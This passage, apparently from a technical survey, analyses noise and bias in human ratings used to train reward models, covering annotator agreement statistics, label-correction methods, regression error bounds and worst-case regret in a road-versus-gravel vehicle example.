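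*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that when the aim is only to catch careless annotators, repeat labels from the same annotator work better than expert labels over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. A careful annotator may disagree with an expert because their tastes differ, so disagreement is a less clear sign of carelessness. Two labels from the same annotator reflect the same taste, so comparing them avoids this problem but cannot reveal a bias in that taste.

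### How closely raters agree

Most published evidence on human ratings of language models consists of agreement statistics, and raw agreement can flatter the raters. Two people who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two people actually agree on 90% of answers, $\kappa$ is only 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

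Lopsided answers can therefore give a low kappa even when people rarely disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports such a case. Pairs of scientists judged 908 points raised in reviews of research papers. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a point was correct, as measured by Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided answers, but kappa differed substantially from AC1.

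For ordered ratings, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement by the square of its size. If two raters have the same average and the same variance $S^2$, this statistic is one minus the mean squared difference divided by $2S^2$. Hence

$$\tfrac12\,E\big[(\tilde v-\tilde v')^2\big] = S^2(1-\kappa),$$

which is the half-variance from repeat scoring in another form.

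HelpSteer2 allows a rough estimate of the error in single ratings. Its setting is close to that of Burchfiel and colleagues, because the researchers trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts ratings, by minimising squared error. At least three people rated each answer. Their agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.465 at first, 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and tightened quality control, and 0.791 in the final dataset. The final helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27. If single ratings varied about as much, their typical error fell from 0.93 points to 0.58 on the scale from 0 to 4, excluding any error that the raters shared.

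Part of this improvement comes from discarding ratings that disagree. Wang and colleagues used up to five annotators per answer and kept the three who agreed most. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings were more than two points apart. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations. Such filtering removes careless ratings, but it can also remove correct ones. If three people share a misconception and give an answer 1, and two give it the 4 it deserves, the filter keeps the three wrong ratings. Ratings two points apart could stay in the dataset, and at least one rating in any such pair is off by at least one point, a quarter of the scale.

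Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report even higher agreement, 0.890, for the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, across 40,476 comparisons in which people chose between two answers on a scale from −3 to 3. They calculated this figure after similar filtering, which they credit for some of the agreement. They also noticed that annotators from one contractor mostly gave clear verdicts, near −2 or 2, while those from another clustered around zero. Differences in prompt difficulty may explain the gap, but the contractors may also have trained their staff to be more or less emphatic. That would be a shared error, which no agreement statistic calculated within one contractor's staff could detect.

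Experts agree much less on harder tasks without such filtering. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.48 between pairs of experts who checked the claims in answers to scientific questions. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for whole panels, was 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.49 on a three-way label. Both alpha values fell below the minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 that the researchers had set in advance.

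Reviewers disagree partly because some are stricter than others. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images and gave the same label 57.6% of the time on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.531. Their average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. The regression can easily correct a constant difference in strictness by including a separate intercept for each reviewer, but a reviewer who is strict only about gravel needs a different correction.

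People also disagree with themselves, to very different degrees. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases, with 73.9% agreement when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a steady preference but reports the opposite with probability $q$, two reports agree with probability $(1-q)^2+q^2$, so 68% agreement implies $q = 0.2$, or one wrong report in five. With only 75 comparisons, the 68% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

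Specialists judging answers in their own field were far steadier. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published researchers with an hour of training chose between two answers to questions about scientific literature. In a sample of 400 questions, experts who judged the same answers again at least two weeks later repeated their verdict in 94% of cases ($\kappa = 0.91$), and a second expert with a similar background agreed with the first in 82% ($\kappa = 0.76$). The gap suggests that these experts held stable opinions that differed from one another, which repeat judgments by the same person would not have shown alone.

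A smaller check gave a result in between. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which duplicates of five questions were hidden among those given to annotators. The annotators repeated their exact rating 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Five duplicates take little effort to add, but they are too few to show how consistency varies between kinds of question.

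Checks against a separate judgment of the right answer are rarer. Three of the SciArena researchers reviewed 150 votes cast on the platform by members of the scientific community. They could not assess 17 because the subject was unfamiliar. Of the other 133, they called 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 (9%) wrong, which suggests that between about 5% and 15% of votes in the pool were wrong. But the researchers saw each vote before judging it, which may have made them lenient, and their own judgment was the only standard.

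Removing inconsistent raters can change the average rating as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Excluding the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a permissive bias in unstable judgments. The limits of the scale may explain part of the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering by consistency would favour severe raters whether or not they were right.

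### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of doubtful ones. The labels are yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an answer is helpful. For each answer $x$, a true "yes" is recorded as "no" with probability $\mu(x)$, and a true "no" is recorded as "yes" with probability $\nu(x)$. Both rates may vary between answers, because people misjudge some more easily than others. Pan and colleagues note that the doubtful labels alone generally don't determine these rates, for much the same reason that scores alone don't determine a reviewer's bias.

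Their method first trains a network to estimate the two rates for every answer. The rates imply a corrected label,

$$\hat r^* = \frac{r - \hat\nu(x)}{1-\hat\mu(x)-\hat\nu(x)},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a recorded "yes" and 0 for a "no". The program adjusts the network until the answers with corrected labels resemble the answers with trusted labels as a group. It measures the resemblance by optimal transport, the smallest total cost of turning one collection into the other. Moving an answer costs more if its label has to change or if the two answers differ in content. In this way a trusted label informs the estimates for similar answers.

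The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ be the model's losses if the true label is "yes" or "no". With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a recorded "yes" receives the loss $(0.9\,\ell_1 - 0.2\,\ell_0)/0.7$ and a recorded "no" receives $(0.8\,\ell_0 - 0.1\,\ell_1)/0.7$. If the true label is "yes", the average loss is

$$0.8\cdot\frac{0.9\,\ell_1 - 0.2\,\ell_0}{0.7} + 0.2\cdot\frac{0.8\,\ell_0-0.1\,\ell_1}{0.7} = \ell_1,$$

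exactly what the true label would have given. The terms in $\ell_0$ cancel. This works for any rates that add up to less than 1, provided the estimates are correct.

In tests on three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels as the trusted set and corrupted the rest. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in uncorrupted test labels that the reward model predicts. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

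| Dataset | No correction | Best competing method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Using a single error rate for all answers, instead of estimating separate rates for each answer, reduced $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. The better reward models also led to better behaviour. A language model trained on the corrected reward scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, compared with 0.665 without correction and 0.749 for the best competing method.

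These tests show that the method can undo errors that the researchers added themselves. They flipped labels at random, at rates based on another reward model's predictions, and treated the datasets' own ratings as the truth. Wang and colleagues report that the original HelpSteer had only one annotator per answer, and they note in the HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. Any errors in those ratings were also in the trusted set and the test set.

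Consistent bias is also harder to correct than random flipping. A reviewer who calls every bad gravel run good has $\nu = 1$ on gravel runs, so the error rates no longer add up to less than 1. That reviewer's "yes" carries no information about whether a gravel run is good, so only the trusted labels can show whether it is.

### Ratings whose errors nobody measured

The dialogue study of El Asri and colleagues used none of these checks. People held 1,734 conversations with a real appointment-booking system. Each person had a two-week calendar and had to negotiate with the system until they found the only slot that suited both sides. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues state that they had no information about the quality of these ratings or the noise in them.

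They fitted a statistical model that predicts a rating from the number of turns, the number of times the system failed to understand, its average confidence in what it heard, and task completion. They used the model's predicted ratings both to learn a reward and to compare policies on satisfaction. The learned policy's predicted satisfaction was 0.18 points higher than the hand-written policy's, even though its task completion was lower. Task completion was measured as the value of the chosen slot to the user plus half its value to the system, rather than as a success rate, so the learned policy produced shorter conversations but worse appointments.

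More training strengthened the trade-off. The policy scored 8.37 with 500 simulated conversations, 8.42 with 1,000 and 8.45 with 1,500, and conversations became shorter each time. The confidence intervals are at most 0.01 either way, but they cover only the randomness of the simulation, not any error in the ratings.

The gain of 0.18 points is about a third of the largest rounding error in a single rating. Random rounding errors would largely average out over 1,734 ratings, but a shared bias would not. The participants were booking pretend appointments and may have cared more about finishing quickly than about which slot they got. If so, they rated short conversations too highly, the fitted model learned the same bias, and the policy that exploited it most received the highest predicted satisfaction.

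## When random errors average out

The worst-case limit on policy loss, $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$, does not shrink as reviewers give more scores, because it allows every error to push the learned reward in the same harmful direction. Independent errors with zero mean rarely all push in the same direction. They partly cancel in the regression, and they cancel more completely as the number of scores grows.

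In the vehicle example, the true scores are 5 for the road run, 4 for the gravel run and 4.5 for the mixed run. Suppose each scoring error is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Least squares estimates the difference between the road and gravel weights as one tenth of the difference between the scores given to the road and gravel runs, so the mixed run's error doesn't affect it. The planner therefore picks policy B only if the error on the gravel run exceeds the error on the road run by more than 1.

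The difference between two such errors lies between −2 and 2, and its density is a triangle peaking at 0. The part of the triangle beyond 1 has base 1 and height 1/4, so its area is 1/8. Choosing B, the wrong option, loses 0.6, so the expected loss is $0.6/8 = 0.075$. For errors of up to 1, the worst-case limit is at least 2.

### Averaging several reviewers

If four people score each run independently, averaging their scores cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, from 1/3 to 1/12. The difference between two runs' average errors then has a variance of 1/6 and a standard deviation of 0.41. A wrong choice requires a difference above 1, or about 2.4 standard deviations. The probability of that is 0.7% under the normal approximation and 0.6% when calculated exactly.

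The last column of the table adds the bias from the original example, so every reviewer also scores the road run 1 point too low and the gravel run 1 point too high.

| Reviewers per run | Chance of choosing B | Expected loss | Chance of choosing B when all over-credit gravel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.075 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 95.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.009 | 98.4% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.004 | 99.4% |

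Averaging leaves the shared bias as it was and removes the random errors that occasionally hid it, so the wrong choice becomes more certain.

Extra scores reduce the error more when they come from different people. Suppose each score has an error variance of 1, of which 0.75 comes from the scorer's lasting quirks. If one person gives four scores, their average has an error variance of $0.75 + 0.25/4 \approx 0.81$. If four people with independent quirks give one score each, the variance falls to 0.25.

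Averaging doesn't change the guaranteed value of $\delta$, since four errors can all equal 1, but it makes large average errors unlikely. The worst-case theorem can therefore be applied with a smaller bound that probably holds. If the reviewers score only the road and gravel runs, the fit is exact, and the theorem guarantees that the planner picks A when both average errors are below 0.3. By the normal approximation, 19 reviewers per run are enough to meet this condition with 95% probability. However, the planner picks A at least that often with only two reviewers per run, because most large errors do not favour gravel over road.

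### Assumptions about the errors

The 2016 limit by El Asri and colleagues, which shrinks as scores accumulate, assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, that the scored trajectories are independent draws from one distribution, and that the error $\eta$ in the score of any trajectory $\tau$ is sub-Gaussian:

$$E\big[e^{\lambda\eta}\,\big|\,\tau\big] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad\text{for every number } \lambda.$$

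This means that large errors become rare at least as quickly as they do in a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that any error that has mean zero and stays within $\pm\delta$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma$ at most $\delta$, which connects the condition to the worst-case analysis. The smallest $\sigma$ that works is $\delta$ for an error that is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ with equal probability, and $\delta/\sqrt3$ for an error spread evenly between the two.

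The inequality must hold separately for every trajectory, and for small $\lambda$ it can hold only if the mean error is zero. El Asri and colleagues call this condition easy to satisfy because bounded scores and features make the errors bounded, but bounded errors can still have a nonzero mean. For example, a reviewer who gives all gravel runs 1 point too many makes bounded errors that violate the condition.

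The last assumption is that no run's feature totals are too extreme compared with those of the others. A number $\rho$, at least 1, measures how extreme they can get and determines how many scores are needed before the limit applies.

### From score errors to policy loss

A regression with $k$ features and $r$ scores absorbs on average a share $k/r$ of the summed squares of independent errors. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the absorbed part has a mean square of

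$$\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{k}{r}\cdot r\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2k}{r}.$$

This is the average squared gap between the scored runs' true scores and the scores the learned reward predicts for them. Only the variance of the errors matters here.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random Design Analysis of Ridge Regression*, extend this to new runs from the same distribution. Let $G$ be the mean squared gap between true and predicted scores for a new run. With probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$,

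$$G \le \frac{\sigma^2\big(k+2\sqrt{kt}+2t\big)}{r},$$

plus terms that vanish faster than $1/r$. With five features, 500 scores and $\sigma = 1$, the average formula gives a typical gap of 0.1, and the leading term of the 95% limit gives 0.21. Hsu and colleagues also show that for errors of equal variance the limit is tight up to constant factors, so no better analysis of least squares would improve the rate.

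El Asri and colleagues turn $G$ into a limit on policy loss in two theorems. Theorem 1 limits the error in the reward of single states. For states drawn from some distribution $\nu$,

$$E_\nu\big[(R(s)-\hat R(s))^2\big] \le \frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m}\,G.$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $E[\psi(\tau)\psi(\tau)^\top]$. It is small if the runs hardly vary in some combination of features, which makes a large error in the corresponding weights hard to detect from the scores. The largest eigenvalue of $E_\nu[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top]$, $\lambda_M$, measures how strongly an error in the weights can affect the reward of a state.

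Theorem 2 concerns $L(s)$, the policy loss on runs that start in state $s$, with starting states drawn from a distribution $\nu'$:

$$E_{\nu'}\big[L(s)^2\big] \le \frac{2(C^*+\hat C)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m}\,G.$$

The proof starts by splitting the loss into undervaluation, planning and overvaluation, as in the proof of the worst-case limit. Undervaluation and overvaluation are discounted sums of reward errors in the states that the two policies visit, and the discount weights in each sum add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The loss is therefore at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the average size of the reward error across these states. Squaring this bound gives the factor $4/(1-\gamma)^2$.

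The final step replaces the states the policies visit with states drawn from $\nu$. If a policy's discounted share of time in a state is $C$ times the state's share under $\nu$, the reward error there may count $C$ times as much. $C^*$ and $\hat C$ are the largest such ratios for the best policy and the chosen one. Multiplying the factor 4 by their average, $(C^*+\hat C)/2$, gives $2(C^*+\hat C)$.

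Corollary 1 inserts the regression limit for $G$. Apart from logarithmic and lower-order terms, the squared policy loss is then at most

$$\frac{2(C^*+\hat C)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2k}{r}.$$

The paper's conclusion describes the improvement as linear in the number of scored trajectories, which is true of the squared loss. The upper bound on the loss itself falls as $1/\sqrt r$, so halving the bound takes four times as many scores.

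| Quantity | Can the organisers find it? |
|---|---|
| Error size $\sigma$ | Its typical size, from residuals or repeated scores, if errors are independent with mean zero |
| Eigenvalues $\lambda_m$ and $\lambda_M$ | Yes, from the features of the recorded runs and of states drawn from $\nu$ |
| Horizon factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Yes: 100 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| State ratio $\hat C$ | Yes, after planning, if the transition probabilities are known |
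| State ratio $C^*$ | No, because it depends on the unknown best policy |

El Asri and colleagues say that the two ratios "can be hardly estimated" and call this a standard problem in reinforcement learning. The coverage factor of the best policy is impossible to calculate for the same reason. If the number of states is finite and $\nu$ gives every state the same probability, the number of states is a crude upper limit on each ratio.

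### How many scores the limits demand

The constants can be worked out in the vehicle example, where both policies are known. Suppose every square on the new map is entirely road or entirely gravel, and let $\nu$ be an equal mixture of the states that A and B visit. Then $C^*$ and $\hat C$ are at most 2, and $\lambda_M$ is 0.5. If the scored runs are random draws from the three kinds, $\lambda_m$ is 33.3. The squared loss is at most

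$$\frac{2\times(2+2)}{0.1^2}\times\frac{0.5}{33.3}\times G = 12\,G.$$

The planner is guaranteed to pick A only if this is below $0.6^2 = 0.36$. When errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bound from Hsu and colleagues, including its lower-order terms, guarantees that choice at 95% confidence after about 300 scores, or 100 for each kind of run. The table of exact probabilities shows that two for each kind are enough.

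Much of the gap comes from the route of the proof. The scores are already totals over whole runs, but the theorems first derive errors in the rewards of single states and then add these up again over the future. A direct calculation avoids the detour. Least squares returns $\hat w = w + (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top\eta$, so for any fixed list of feature totals $p$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w\cdot p) = \sigma^2\,p^\top(M^\top M)^{-1}p.$$

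For the difference between A and B, $p = (6,-6)$, the variance is $0.72\,\sigma^2 = 0.24$. The learned advantage of A therefore has a standard deviation of 0.49 around a mean of 0.6. The variance formula contains no state ratios or eigenvalues and needs no assumption about where the runs came from, which removes the reason Burchfiel and colleagues gave for not studying sample sizes.

The variance formula applies to two policies chosen in advance. A planner searches among many policies and tends to find one whose value the errors have inflated. Replacing $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2(k+2\sqrt{kt}+2t)$ gives a limit that holds for all policies at once with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$. In the vehicle example, nine scores per run are then enough to guarantee the choice of A with 95% confidence. When the best policy is unknown, the organisers would have to search for the pair of policies with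 the largest value of $p^\top(M^\top M)^{-1}p$.

Corollary 1 also requires at least $6\rho^2k\ln(9k/q)$ scores, where $q$ is the accepted probability of failure. With five features and $q = 0.05$, that is at least 205 scores, even for the most favourable runs. The satellite experiments of Burchfiel and colleagues used at most 30.

### When the mean error is not zero

Hsu and colleagues also analyse regressions in which the average response is not a linear function of the measured quantities. Their result applies to systematic errors in the scores. Let $b(\tau)$ be the mean error that reviewers make on trajectory $\tau$. As scores accumulate, least squares approaches the weights that best reproduce $w\cdot\psi(\tau) + b(\tau)$, the true score plus the bias.

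If the bias is a linear function of the feature totals, as with the reviewer who over-credits gravel, the regression approaches the biased weights at the same rate, $\sigma^2k/r$, as it would approach the true weights without the bias.

A bias averages out over many runs if it is uncorrelated with every feature total. Suppose reviewers add a point when the sun is shining in the recording and subtract one when it is not. These errors are systematic because they repeat each time the reviewers watch the same run. But if both kinds of weather are equally common and unrelated to the terrain, the errors cancel across runs. In the analysis of Hsu and colleagues, such a bias adds a term to the squared error that shrinks as $1/r$, just like noise. Scoring more runs reduces this term, but having more people score the same runs does not.

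### What the simulations tested

Both research groups tested their methods with computer-generated scores. For the satellite map, Burchfiel and colleagues simulated a reviewer by multiplying each true score by a random factor, which at the highest noise setting was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The regression used five features that estimated the share of each terrain type from pixel colours. With the highest noise, the learned policy reached almost 0.8 of the best policy's value after nine random runs, averaged over 20 trials. With five rating bins, it reached above 0.8, averaged over 10 trials.

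These figures are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report what a random policy would earn. That baseline matters because the scale counts the lowest reward as zero, which makes road worth 20 instead of 10 and grass 11 instead of 1. A vehicle that drove only on grass would score 0.55 relative to one that drove only on road. If the best policy could stay on the road throughout, a ratio of 0.8 would mean an average reward of 6 on the original scale, compared with 10 for the best policy.

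The worst-case limit rules nothing out in this experiment, because an error can be as large as the largest true score, and twice that is at least the whole range of true scores. An adversary allowed errors of the same size could report zero for every run, leaving the planner with a reward of zero everywhere. The random factors did far less damage because they were unrelated to the terrain. They also never turned a positive score into a negative one, as errors of a fixed size could have done when added to scores near zero.

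Noise did more harm when Burchfiel and colleagues replaced the five features with about 63,000. Performance remained good when scores changed by at most an eighth and dropped noticeably beyond that. The formula $\sigma^2k/r$ does not cover the lasso, but the result is consistent with its reasoning, since a model with more features can fit more of the errors. In another test, three simulated drivers supplied runs from the left half of the map, and the learned policy drove on the right half. One driver got stuck permanently among trees, another could get out with probability one half at each attempt, and the third moved in a random direction half the time. They report that the learned reward still worked well on the unseen half with a reasonable number of runs.

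El Asri and colleagues used 50 randomly generated decision processes, each with 100 states, five actions and ten possible next states per action. Each state had a random reward between 0 and 1. They generated ten sets of runs from a random policy for each process, added a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 to each score, and rounded the result to a whole number. The loss fell towards zero as the number of runs grew from 100 to 1,000. Unlike Burchfiel and colleagues, they plotted the error of a random policy for comparison.

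In a second test, El Asri and colleagues fixed the number of runs at 500 and raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 5. The learned policies were good at low noise and became worse and more variable as it rose. They describe a standard deviation of 1 as 10% of the highest possible score, but random runs seldom come near that maximum. If the rewards along a long run behave like independent draws, true scores cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.66, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 was larger than the spread of the true scores.

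Learning was still possible because the random errors averaged out. Each state had one feature, so $k = 100$, and $\sigma^2k/r$ implies a typical error in a predicted score of about 0.47 with 500 runs and about 0.33 with 1,000. Corollary 1 doesn't apply to these tests because it requires at least 5,900 scores for 100 features and 95% confidence.

Neither experiment came close to the worst case, because a random number generator produced the errors without using the features. The rounding errors depended on the true scores, but they switched direction from one step of the scale to the next, so they were unlikely to favour one type of terrain.

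### Noisy scores in later methods

Later methods train neural networks as reward functions and allow for scoring errors in the training itself. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, ask a teacher to score runs from 0 to 10 while a simulated robot is learning. The program converts the scores into comparisons between pairs of runs. It trains the reward to predict which run of each pair the teacher prefers, with less confidence when the scores are close. If the scores differ by $g$, the target probability for the better run is

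$$1 - \frac{1}{2(g+2)^2},$$

which is 0.92 for a difference of half a point and 0.99 for five points. Liu and colleagues describe the target as approaching 0.5 for similar scores, but with the constant of 2 that they used it stays well above that.

They tested the method with a scripted teacher whose scores contained normally distributed errors with a variance of 0.4 or 0.8, rounded to half points. With a variance of 0.4, the method did better than fixed targets, either fully confident or softened by a constant amount, in a running task and a button-pressing task. With a variance of 0.8, it did better only in button pressing. Each result is based on three training runs.

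Liu and colleagues argue for scores partly because they yield more data than direct comparisons, since 300 scores give 44,850 pairs. But the errors in those pairs are far from independent, because a single misjudged run appears in 299 of them. The pairs therefore average out errors only as well as 300 scores would.

Liu and colleagues also ran a trial with at most four people, who trained a good button-pressing policy with about 300 scores. The scoring screen showed four earlier runs with their scores to help people stay consistent. Seeing earlier scores probably reduces day-to-day inconsistency, but it may also lead people to repeat an early misjudgment when they score later runs, and errors repeated this way do not average out.

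The robot study by Kharyal and colleagues is better evidence about human errors. Seven people each rated 100 recordings of a simulated reaching arm, and six each rated 100 of a hopping robot. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings, so one person's biases could not cancel another's. The resulting policies earned only slightly less of the simulator's own reward than policies trained on ratings calculated from that reward. Any biases the raters had therefore did little harm in these two tasks. Both tasks have a fairly obvious goal, so raters are less likely to be misled about skill than when they judge a driver or an essay.

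### Better ratings or more ratings

An organisation with a fixed budget can buy many cheap scores or fewer careful ones. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses this choice for REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a policy directly, using the rewards from a number of recorded runs to estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the total reward. If the reward at each step contains independent noise with mean zero, the estimate remains correct on average, and the noise adds variance at most proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of runs.

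Suppose paying $c$ to rate one run gives ratings with noise variance $\sigma^2(c)$. A budget of $B$ buys $B/c$ runs, so the upper bound on the added variance is proportional to $c\,\sigma^2(c)/B$. The best price minimizes $c\,\sigma^2(c)$. The same rule applies to regression on scores, because substituting $r = B/c$ into $\sigma^2k/r$ gives $k\,c\,\sigma^2(c)/B$.

Timor and colleagues consider several ways noise might depend on the price of a rating. If the variance falls with price $c$ as $c^{-p}$, the organisation should buy the best ratings available when $p$ is above 1 and the cheapest when it is below 1. If the variance falls linearly and reaches zero at some price, both the cheapest ratings and the perfect ones are good choices, and a price halfway between is the worst. If some noise remains at any price, the cheapest ratings are best.

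Paying several independent reviewers to score the same run is the case $p = 1$. Four reviewers cost four times as much as one, and averaging their scores divides the variance by four, so the product of cost and variance stays the same. By this formula, four scores on each of 100 runs are worth as much as one score on each of 400. In practice, the 400 runs can improve coverage, while repeated scores make it possible to estimate the size of the independent errors.

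The balance shifts if reviewers share errors that vary at random from run to run, such as those caused by the weather in the recording. More reviewers cannot remove these, which favours scoring more runs. Producing a run costs money too, however, and that favours getting more out of each one. If a run costs $c_0$ to produce and $a$ per score, and the shared and individual errors have variances $s^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the best number of reviewers per run is the $m$ that minimises $(c_0+ma)(s^2+\sigma^2/m)$:

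$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_0\,\sigma^2}{a\,s^2}}.$$

When producing a run costs as much as four scores and the shared variance is a quarter of the individual variance, the formula gives four reviewers.

Sometimes part of the data budget must also go toward learning how actions change the state. In an artificial environment, Timor and colleagues found that the squared error of a learned reward fell roughly as the number of samples to the power −0.96, while the error in predicting the next state fell only as the number of samples to the power −0.11. The reward samples in that test contained no noise, and the exponents depend on the environment and the networks, so they don't show how quickly a reward learned from human ratings would improve with more data.

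All these price rules assume errors with mean zero. With biased rewards, Timor and colleagues prove, the mean squared error of the REINFORCE estimate is a variance that shrinks with the number of runs plus a squared bias that does not. The right purchase then depends on the size of the budget. Suppose a casual reviewer charges 1 per score, with an error variance of 1 and a bias that shifts predicted scores by 0.2. An expert charges 10, with a variance of 0.25 and no bias. With five features, the expected squared errors in a predicted score are

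$$0.2^2 + \frac{5\times1\times1}{B} \quad\text{(casual)}, \qquad \frac{5\times10\times0.25}{B} \quad\text{(expert)}.$$

The casual reviewer is the better choice for budgets up to about 190, and the expert is better above that. If the organisers ignored the bias, the casual reviewer would look better at every budget. They can learn the size of the bias only by comparing some of the scores with known true scores.

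## Choosing a policy when only a limit on the error is known

Organisers who cannot measure a bias may still be able to justify a limit on its size. Least squares ignores this limit, so it returns the same reward weights whether the reviewers are accurate to within a tenth of a point or three points. The alternative is to keep every reward consistent with both the scores and the limit, then choose a policy that performs acceptably well under all of them.

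### Consistent rewards

Let $\delta$ now stand for an assumed upper limit on the scoring errors. Reward weights $u$ are consistent if they reproduce every given score to within $\delta$:

$$W(\delta) = \{\,u : \tilde v_i - \delta \;\le\; u\cdot\psi(\tau_i) \;\le\; \tilde v_i + \delta \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r\,\}.$$

Each score contributes two linear inequalities, so the rewards consistent with the scores form a region with flat sides. If the true reward is linear in the features and no error exceeds $\delta$, the true weights lie in this region, whether the errors are random or systematic. If the scored runs leave some weight undetermined, such as the weight of sand when no run crossed any, the region is unbounded in that direction, and the organisers have to add their own limits.

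In the vehicle example, the reviewer scores the road run 4, the gravel run 5 and the mixed run 4.5. With $\delta = 1$, the weight of road must lie between 0.3 and 0.5 and the weight of gravel between 0.4 and 0.6. The mixed run's score limits the sum of the weights to between 0.7 and 1.1, which already follows from the first two ranges. The rewards consistent with the scores therefore fill a square. The true weights, 0.5 and 0.4, are at one of its corners because the reviewer misjudged both the road and gravel runs by the full point.

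Inequalities can also handle scores at the end of the scale. A maximum score shows only that the run deserves at least about that much, so the organisers can drop its upper inequality. If the form stops at 4 and an error-free reviewer gives all three runs that score, the remaining inequalities require only that each weight be at least 0.4. They do not settle how road compares with gravel.

### Worst-case regret

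The regret of a policy $\pi$ under weights $u$ is the value it gives up compared with the best policy for those weights. Its worst-case regret is the largest such loss over all consistent rewards:

$$\max_{u\in W(\delta)}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \big(u\cdot\mu(\pi') - u\cdot\mu(\pi)\big).$$

Policy A has feature totals of (8, 2) and policy B has (2, 8), so A's advantage over B is six times the difference between the road weight and the gravel weight. Within the square, that difference runs from $0.3-0.6 = -0.3$ to $0.5-0.4 = 0.1$, so A's advantage lies between −1.8 and 0.6. Choosing B can therefore lose at most 0.6, compared with 1.8 for A. The general limit on policy loss, $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$, is 2 here.

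A mixture of the policies has a lower worst-case regret than either policy alone. Suppose the vehicle follows A on a randomly chosen share $q$ of its trips. If the true weights favour road as strongly as possible, the mixture loses $0.6(1-q)$ per trip on average, and if they favour gravel as strongly as possible, it loses $1.8q$. These losses are equal at $q = 1/4$, which gives the lowest worst-case regret, 0.45. A single route with totals of (3.5, 6.5) would have the same worst-case regret without randomness.

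The same rule appears in medicine and economics, where analysts decide whom to treat using data in which unrecorded factors may have influenced who received treatment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that randomising balances the worst-case regret when the data are consistent with treatment either helping or harming. When the data show which it does, the best rule always makes the same choice. If randomising is not allowed, the analyst adds the upper and lower limits of the treatment's effect and treats if the sum is positive. For A's advantage the sum is $0.6-1.8 = -1.2$, so the choice is B.

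Linear programming duality shows where the numbers 0.6 and 1.8 come from. Let $D = \mu(\pi')-\mu(\pi)$ be the difference between two policies' feature totals. If any consistent weights exist, then

$$\max_{u\in W(\delta)} u\cdot D \;=\; \min_{\lambda}\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_i\tilde v_i + \delta\sum_i|\lambda_i| \;:\; \sum_i\lambda_i\psi(\tau_i) = D\Big\},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ may be negative. The first sum is the advantage that the given scores imply for $\pi'$, and the second is an allowance for error. For A over B, as in the earlier comparison of the two policies, the scores imply an advantage of −0.6 and the allowance is 1.2, which gives 0.6. For B over A the scores imply +0.6, and the same allowance gives 1.8.

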